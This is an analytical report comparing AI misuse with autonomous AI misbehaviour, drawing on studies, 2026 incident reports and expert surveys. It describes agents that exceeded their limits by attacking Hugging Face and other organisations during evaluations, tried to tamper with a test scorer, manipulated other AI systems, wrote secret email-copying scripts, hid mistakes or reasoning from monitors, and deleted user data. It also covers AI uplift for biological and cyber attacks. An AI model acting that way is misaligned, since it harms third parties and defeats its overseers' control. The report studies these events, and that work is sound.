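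Zhang and colleagues' study also has weaknesses. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other, and all of them knew whether they had AI. These flaws alone probably could not produce a fourfold difference. The result is good evidence that AI helps novices with the knowledge that dangerous biology requires, but the laboratory trial suggests that they lack more than knowledge.

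Safeguards did not seem to hinder the novices. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, even though Zhang and colleagues, unlike Hong and colleagues, report no special arrangement to turn the safeguards off.

### Hacking tests and persuasion

Researchers usually test hacking differently, by letting a model work alone and counting what it achieves. Check Point Research reports that on one set of tests involving the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and Claude Mythos produced 181. That is a very large increase in capability, but the results do not measure how much a model helps a person, since no group of human hackers attempted the tests without one.

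The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models in simulations, where some have attacked targets outside their assigned task. A simulation is safer than a real network and easier to repeat, but it can make an attack look easier than it would be on a real one. It may have no security staff to notice an intruder and shut down the system. Its designers also build in a way to get in, and an attacker may face no penalty for setting off an alarm.

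A simulation can also understate the danger, because real criminals do not have to break into one particular organisation. A method that works against only 1% of targets will usually fail in a test on a single network, but a criminal who tries it on 300 independent targets can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This matters for the opportunistic attackers in Anthropic's cases, who searched the internet for weak points and did not care much whose they were.

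In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A political campaign or a fraudster could hire skilled people instead of using AI, so expert humans are a sensible standard for judging how much AI adds.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once someone is in a conversation. The propagandists failed at an earlier stage, since hardly anyone read their fake news sites, so the two findings are compatible. Fraudsters on dating apps don't have this problem, because users are there to talk to strangers. Persuasive AI may therefore be most dangerous where people are already willing to start a conversation.

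### What developers' thresholds add

AI developers also judge the potential for misuse themselves, by setting thresholds of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards and announcing whether a new model has reached them. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. The announcement describes what the model could do and doesn't count actual attacks.

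Anthropic's findings on biology are harder to interpret. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true if the threshold requires more than significant uplift. But anyone who heard only that the model was below the threshold would underestimate the risk.

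These judgements are useful because developers can test a model before release and without its safeguards, but developers also have a commercial interest in the results. A developer may place a model in a higher category as a precaution, or hesitate to do so because stronger safeguards annoy customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much either motive influenced a decision unless they can see the tests.

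Anthropic has become less sure of its biology tests. It says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer offer the same assurance about current models. Its September cases include five in which scientists used Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names for that reason. These five are not established cases of misuse under the definition used here.

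AI helped these scientists to very different degrees. One spent weeks planning influenza research with two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judges that the AI's contribution was mostly clerical. Another used the more capable Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses in about an hour. The second case shows that AI can save a scientist substantial time, but getting from a grant application to a weapon would still take much more work.

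These cases also suggest that studies of novices may miss an important group, people who are already trained. A trained virologist has the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked, so AI might help with the work that remains, or it might add very little because the virologist already knows most of what it can offer. A trial with novices cannot show which is true.

### Established, plausible and unmeasured

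It is well established that people use AI for espionage, data theft and fraud, and to make sexual images of others without their consent. P, the probability of harm, can therefore be set close to 1 for all of these over the next year. How much of the harm AI adds is uncertain. To use invented figures, if AI plays a part in crimes that cost $10 billion, and criminals would have caused $7 billion of that without it, only $3 billion counts towards the size of the AI risk. Threat reports do not contain the real figures.

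AI could plausibly help someone carry out a biological attack that kills very large numbers of people. Models clearly provide knowledge that novices lack, and Anthropic believes that one of its models could help well-resourced groups. Evidence is lacking on whether models help with the practical work of putting that knowledge to use. AI that persuades people better than experts do could also plausibly change an election, but most of the propaganda in Anthropic's cases reached few readers.

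These studies do not measure how much current models help trained scientists, or how much they help hackers beyond what ordinary tools allow. Researchers could get a first estimate for hackers fairly cheaply by giving hackers of similar skill the same practice network, letting half of them use AI, and comparing how far each group gets. Misuse by people who run open-weight models on their own machines is harder to study, because no provider monitors it and the victims usually cannot tell that AI was involved.

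## What AI systems have done beyond their instructions

Most known cases of autonomous misbehaviour that affected real organisations date from 2026. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an Alibaba agent model, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. The 2026 cases did more damage, and several were discovered only when an AI company reviewed its own records.

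### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. The agents reached the internet, compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

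OpenAI later invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Of these, 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to gather information for the "collective".

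In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool or tamper with it. This is more worrying, because an agent that controls the scoring can pass without being able to do any of the work.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a complaint against OpenAI on 16 November. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that Bonta alleges 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days. According to the complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. No court has yet tested these allegations.

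Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. It then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended all hacking evaluations the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses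 that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed.

The harm varied between cases. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then stopped. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then read a user's personal information in someone else's system.

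Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents affected six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. This low rate offers limited reassurance, because in most of those runs the model may never have had a real system within reach.

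### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate when it connected agents to the internet on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, or about one in 12, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

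Some agents sent malicious files to real people, and some planted instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had disabled the developers' safety filters for the test, and that no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI described one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 as its clearest example so far of an AI system behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without anyone specifically requesting it.

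The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. A second testing organisation disclosed its own cases on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, across the two disclosures, some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

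### The Australian Medicare portal and other OpenAI cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article based on one in Science Focus, adds that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether the incident had affected other government systems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the Californian complaint similarly alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases, which held health information. This evidence is weaker than that for the Hugging Face case because it comes from a second-hand press report and an untested lawsuit.

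In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November did no harm, but it is stranger than the others. An internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October. Partway through, a summary replaced the model's earlier working history, a routine way to save space. The summary was accurate, but *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model then searched for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it could not find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt its workspace, and it wrote scripts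 that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the scripts. The model had not run them, and no email went out.

In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode.

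### Agents already in people's hands

Almost all of these agents were in tests or training, but released products have also exceeded their instructions. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that the model had deleted files and whole databases without permission. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is better evidence of the data loss than of its cause.

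In November, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* described two further products. Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private Signal messages, which the employee discovered only when Muse sent a reminder to answer one. Meta called the reported cases "isolated incidents". NewCore, a security company, counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to open its employees' email, calendar and other accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts exposed data, and NewCore had a reason to publicise them because it sells protection against such behaviour.

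### Careless companies or wayward systems

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the newspaper columnist Michael Hiltzik blame human negligence for the incidents, as do many people who work in computer security. The July attack strongly supports their view. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to the Californian complaint, the signs included an agent that OpenAI found on the internet on 26 May, an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June and a service failure on 4 July. The complaint alleges that OpenAI resumed testing three days later without closer monitoring.

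IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to large gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports an important part of this case by acknowledging that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that whoever releases an agent should be responsible for what it does, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone.

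Negligence explains how a test came to harm a real company, why the attack lasted for days and why Anthropic took three months to notice its April incident. It does not explain why the agents attacked anyone, because an agent that has the opportunity to attack need not take it.

AISI's test is the best evidence that the model matters too. AISI ran all seven models with internet access and without the usual filters, and nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5. It overstepped in nine of its runs, out of about 17 if AISI divided the 122 runs evenly, while five of the other models never did. Any carelessness in the set-up presumably applied to all seven, so Mythos 5's training or abilities must account for much of the difference.

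At a conference in November, Stuart Russell emphasised what the systems did, saying that OpenAI had asked its agents to do well in an exam and that they "decided to go and steal information from another company". He called this a "significant loss of control" event and warned that others could occur in financial markets. Schneier shares some of this view, although he holds the owner responsible. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), he calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

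Russell's reading explains why similar behaviour appeared at several organisations with different staff and procedures. It is less clear that the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI had set the goal of a good score, and most of what the agents did was a means to it. The closest thing to an exception is that some agents risked failing their own exercise to help the others. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI's list of four patterns behind the attack, including "agents adopting goals from one another". But an agent might also have helped because it expected to benefit from what the others found.

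The secret email scripts are a better example of a goal that nobody had set, since they had nothing to do with the fitness document. Negligence explains little here, because the monitoring worked. However, the agent seems to have been confused about which task it had, and there is no sign of a lasting plan. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material a model will read. If so, the case counts as misalignment in Shah and colleagues' broad sense, even though the agent had no hostile purpose.

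How much the agents understood is also disputed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But according to the Californian complaint, one agent noted during the attack that it was acting against a third party and might be outside the intended scope. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shows that another agent judged the plan malicious and refused to join. AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real people. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models at Anthropic first assumed they were in a simulation but behaved differently once there was evidence that they were not.

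Blaming negligence helps a prosecutor, who needs a defendant, while treating the problem as common to the whole industry helps a company accused of negligence. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem.

OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports blaming either failure alone. OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents early if it had used the guardrails from its released products. Agents that respected the limits of the exercise would have done no harm, however poor the security. Either change could have prevented the attack, so evidence that OpenAI was careless does not show that its models were aligned.

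Nobody has yet shown which part of the training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether a developer's planned remedies address the cause. If investigators traced the attack to one faulty reward, developers could correct that reward, but similar behaviour under many different rewards would be much better evidence for Russell's fear.

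### Whether more capable models misbehave more

Simulations that AISI reported in September 2026 give the clearest sign that the problem grows with capability. AISI looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or services the victim relies on. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

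That is an increase by a factor of 4.6, but it could have two quite different causes. A completed attack requires the model to try and then to succeed:

**share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed**

The attempt and success rates below are invented, and both explanations produce the results that AISI found.

| Explanation | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Completed attacks |
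|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is only more skilful | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |
| Astra only tries more often | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |

If the first explanation is right, Astra is no more inclined to overstep than Sol was, so alignment has not become worse. The harm to victims would be the same, but the remedy might differ, because making the model less skilled at attacks would also make it less useful to defenders.

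GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different measure. During training, OpenAI found some agents writing instructions into their working summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that this occurred in 2.15% of the monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model can therefore misbehave less in one respect while doing more damage in another. In the vending-machine simulations described earlier, deception also disappeared in one Claude model and returned in a later one.

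OpenAI could count only the concealment that its monitoring detected, so the figure might have fallen partly because models got better at hiding it. Business Standard cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving human monitors misleading explanations. Anonymous claims are not enough to establish how common this is, but they are a reason not to treat the lower figure as proof of better behaviour.

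OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This suggests that the problem persists. It does not show that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's standard for release may have become stricter since the spring, after the summer's incidents.

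More capable AI may also help to solve the problem. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had automated AI researchers work on alignment failures, and they managed to mitigate them. This is encouraging for failures that people can already identify and measure. Undetected failures are harder to hand to an automated researcher because there is no score for judging its success.

Incident counts do not settle the matter either. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, Hindustan Times reports. That was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, and heavy publicity at the time probably made people more likely to report what they saw.

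Overall harm can rise even if each new model misbehaves less often, because the number of incidents also depends on how many tasks people give to agents. If a new model misbehaves one eighth as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by a quarter.

### Comparing the two records

Misuse has produced more known victims so far, and the people behind it meant to profit from them or hurt them. The two records differ in other ways as well:

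| | Misuse | Autonomous misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Hundreds of organisations and many thousands of individuals | Hugging Face, a small number of other organisations, and users of some released agents |
| Money | Theft, extortion and fraud, with no reliable total | Mostly repair work and lost data, with no reliable total |
| Intent | A person wants the harm or what it brings | Nobody asked for the harm, and what the agents understood is disputed |
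| Who usually finds it | AI companies that monitor their users, and security firms | AI companies that review their own tests, and sometimes victims or outside researchers |
| What is probably missing | Careful criminals and users of open-weight models | Incidents that developers have not noticed or have not published |

The direct cost of even the largest agent incident may have been small. If ten people at Hugging Face spent two weeks on repairs, at $5,000 a week each, the bill would have been $100,000. All of these figures except the two weeks are invented, and they leave out any loss of customers' trust. But a single successful fraud against a large business could cost more than that.

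When a developer's own agents attack a company without anyone intending it, the harm is easier to end than criminal misuse. The developer can stop the test and retrain the model, whereas a criminal who loses one account can open another or switch to a different model. This holds only while the developer controls the computers on which the agents run, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into some of those computers too.

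The evidence on agents probably exaggerates how often they misbehave in everyday use. Many of the tests asked models to hack and removed the safeguards that customers' agents have. A rate of one run in 12 under those conditions is weak evidence of how often an agent that books hotels would misbehave. OpenAI warned that the six cases it published in September do not show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

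The record probably also leaves out many incidents. According to the Californian complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 cases public. Announcing that it has caught a criminal makes a company look vigilant, while reporting an attack by its own agents means admitting a failure and may provide evidence for a lawsuit. Companies therefore probably publish a smaller share of their agent incidents than of the misuse they detect.

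Outside investigators can only partly correct this while the developer decides what they may examine. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days at its offices, but their remit did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. One reader of their findings on LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that US transport safety investigators have after a crash. Wider use of agents may also help, because employees and customers can report what they see. That is how the Muse and Grok Bot cases came to light, without either developer announcing them first.

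## What experts rank first, and where research effort goes

Past harms can't establish whether misuse or autonomous misbehaviour will be worse in future, so people who argue about the ranking often turn to expert opinion. In most of the recent surveys, experts ranked misuse ahead of AI systems that act against people's wishes, though sometimes by a small margin. None of the surveys included a question about which risk researchers should work on first.

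O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers around the world for their biggest worry. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists in AI risk how much harm each of 24 risks would do. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed American security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The most recent results come from the news site Cybernews, which polled AI researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

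| Survey | Fieldwork | Answers | Question | Misuse | AI acting against people's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | The one thing about AI that most worries you | Malicious use, 10.6% | Alignment and control, 4.0%; existential risk, 3.4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 people, 34 to 163 per risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | Weapons and cyberattacks, 21% | Misalignment, about 17% |
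| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | 111 | Top three AI threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse, 72% | People gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% |
| Cybernews, in Alliancy | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | Main danger of the next ten years | Malicious use, 37.9% | Misalignment, below 28.2% |

### The biggest single worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team kept 4,260 replies, of which 3,718 answered the question about worries. Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use came first, followed by "misuse" (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%), but no worry dominated.

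In this survey, "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said who would misuse AI or whether that person would mean harm. The team's example of a "misuse" answer, though, is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. This ambiguity does not change the ranking, because malicious use alone accounts for 10.6% of answers, while alignment and existential risk together account for at most 7.4%.

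O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that this risk receives. The figure does show that few researchers consider it their biggest worry. But the question asked for only one worry, so the figure cannot show how many consider extinction a serious possibility. A researcher who thinks AI is 90% likely to flood elections with lies and 10% likely to end humanity might well give election lies as their answer.

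Answers also varied with respondents' expectations about future AI. Of the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. Some of the disagreement about which risk is worse therefore probably comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. This removes disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question, without letting a famous or forceful person sway the group. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

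For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

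| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI. It leads misalignment by about four points, a small gap compared with its 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. "Dangerous capabilities" cannot break this near-tie, because it includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the top two rows. Partly because of this overlap, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the percentages together.

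Misalignment ranks lower when the risks are ordered by average severity. Weapons and cyberattacks then tie for first place with two other risks, while misalignment drops out of the top five and false information enters it. Yet the experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, less than they gave misalignment. They probably expect false information to do moderate harm in almost every scenario, and misalignment to do either little harm or a great deal.

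Cyberattacks may rank higher because of how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A wave of cybercrime could exceed even the higher threshold without killing anyone. According to MIT Sloan, co-author Peter Slattery thinks AI is particularly well suited to attacking the software that most infrastructure depends on.

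The definition also puts a million deaths in the same category as extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that every catastrophe kills two million people, except that one misalignment catastrophe in 100 kills all eight billion. Using the percentages without new safeguards, expected deaths would be:

- **misuse:** 21% × 2 million = 420,000
- **misalignment:** 17% × (99% × 2 million + 1% × 8 billion) = about 13.9 million

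Misalignment would then be about 33 times as bad, despite being less likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks misuse could also kill everyone would get a different answer. The survey results can't show which answer is right, because no question covered how far beyond a million the deaths might go.

The second column of percentages is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring R, the share of a risk that extra work removes. The experts estimated that practical safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and 47% for misalignment, so they seem to consider the two about equally reducible. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the safeguards or the resources they would need. If the safeguards against misalignment needed twice as many researchers, R per researcher would be much lower for misalignment. The team also points out that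 a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall.

### Practitioners and company leaders

Most of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents have spent their careers thinking about human adversaries. Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The question was about threats to national security, which would also bring hostile states and terrorists to mind, so it is not surprising that misuse came first. Automated disinformation was second, at 51%. The option closest to loss of control, people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, tied for third with security flaws in those systems. Even that option is not quite autonomous misbehaviour, because people can willingly hand over decisions to systems that do exactly as they are told.

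The same respondents gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of their estimates ran from 15% to 75%. Many of them apparently expect such a loss of control to fall short of mass death, which may explain why they still put misuse first. Only 26% saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

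The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The institute would presumably have preferred uncontrolled AI to rank as the main fear, so its influence is unlikely to explain why misuse came first.

People who run AI companies may share the practitioners' view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a killer pathogen. They fear that AI will help a malicious person create one before governments and companies have good ways to detect and stop it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some people who expect AI to become very powerful also fear misuse.

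### Why the answers differ

The percentages in different surveys are not comparable, partly because people answer differently when they choose from a list than when they write their own answers. O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same people both ways. Given a list of harms, respondents put cybercrime in their top three, along with disinformation and the use of data without consent. In their own words, only 0.9% named fraud and 1.2% named security, although some worries about cybercrime were probably counted under malicious use. People given a list see dangers they would not have thought of, and they may be able to choose several. This difference in format is probably a large part of why misuse scored 72% among security practitioners and only about 11% among researchers.

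The wording of a question can also change how large a risk appears. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. But a randomly chosen group that was asked about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control" advanced AI gave a median of 10%. The second probability cannot logically be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

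Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, objecting that many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that asking researchers for such probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The gap between 5% and 10% supports these critics, at least on the size of the risk.

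Their objection is less damaging to the ranking, because researchers worried more about human misuse even if the questions were biased towards fear of rogue AI. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, worried the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, at 73%. An AI system with badly set goals was not among the top five.

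Who replies matters at least as much. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, who had been invited to a meeting about such risks, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it or attend such a meeting, so this poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and each participant rated the risks in their own speciality.

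Familiarity with the arguments may also play a part. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments, but others may find the subject far-fetched and so have little reason to learn its vocabulary. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and comparing the two halves' views afterwards.

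Finally, most of the surveys took place before the incidents of summer 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers on 15 July, six days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Only the Cybernews poll came afterwards. Its respondents still ranked malicious use above misalignment, with structural effects, such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power, in second place.

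The Cybernews poll was small, with 39 people (37.9%) choosing malicious use and 29 (28.2%) choosing structural effects. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the 37.9% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The poll is modest evidence that the summer did not make misalignment the main fear of most researchers. It cannot show whether the incidents moved opinion toward misalignment, because that would require asking the same question before and after them.

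### How research effort divides

Someone can worry most about misuse and still think the next grant should go to alignment. The closest survey questions are about funding, but they do not cover the two risks. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents wanted more government money for AI in healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, compared with about 17 under an even split.

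Only about 1 to 2% of AI publications concern safety, according to published estimates. This supports the complaint that safety as a whole gets little attention, but it does not show how the work divides between misuse and misbehaviour. Some of those papers address neither. For example, a method that helps a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog counts as safety research, but it involves neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving AI.

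Much of the rest could count towards both. Suppose that, of 100 safety papers, 30 are only about misuse, 30 are only about misbehaviour and 40 help with both, perhaps by improving the monitoring of agents. Misuse then receives 30% of the effort if we count only the specialised papers and 70% if we count every paper that helps, and the same is true of misbehaviour. Two people could therefore look at the same 100 papers and each honestly report that the risk they care about is the neglected one.

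Some research is also never published. A security team that discovers how criminals get past a model's safeguards may keep the method secret so that others cannot copy it, and governments classify much of their work on biological weapons. AI companies also keep some alignment research to themselves, but they have less reason to fear that criminals will exploit it. A count of papers therefore probably understates work on misuse more than work on misbehaviour.

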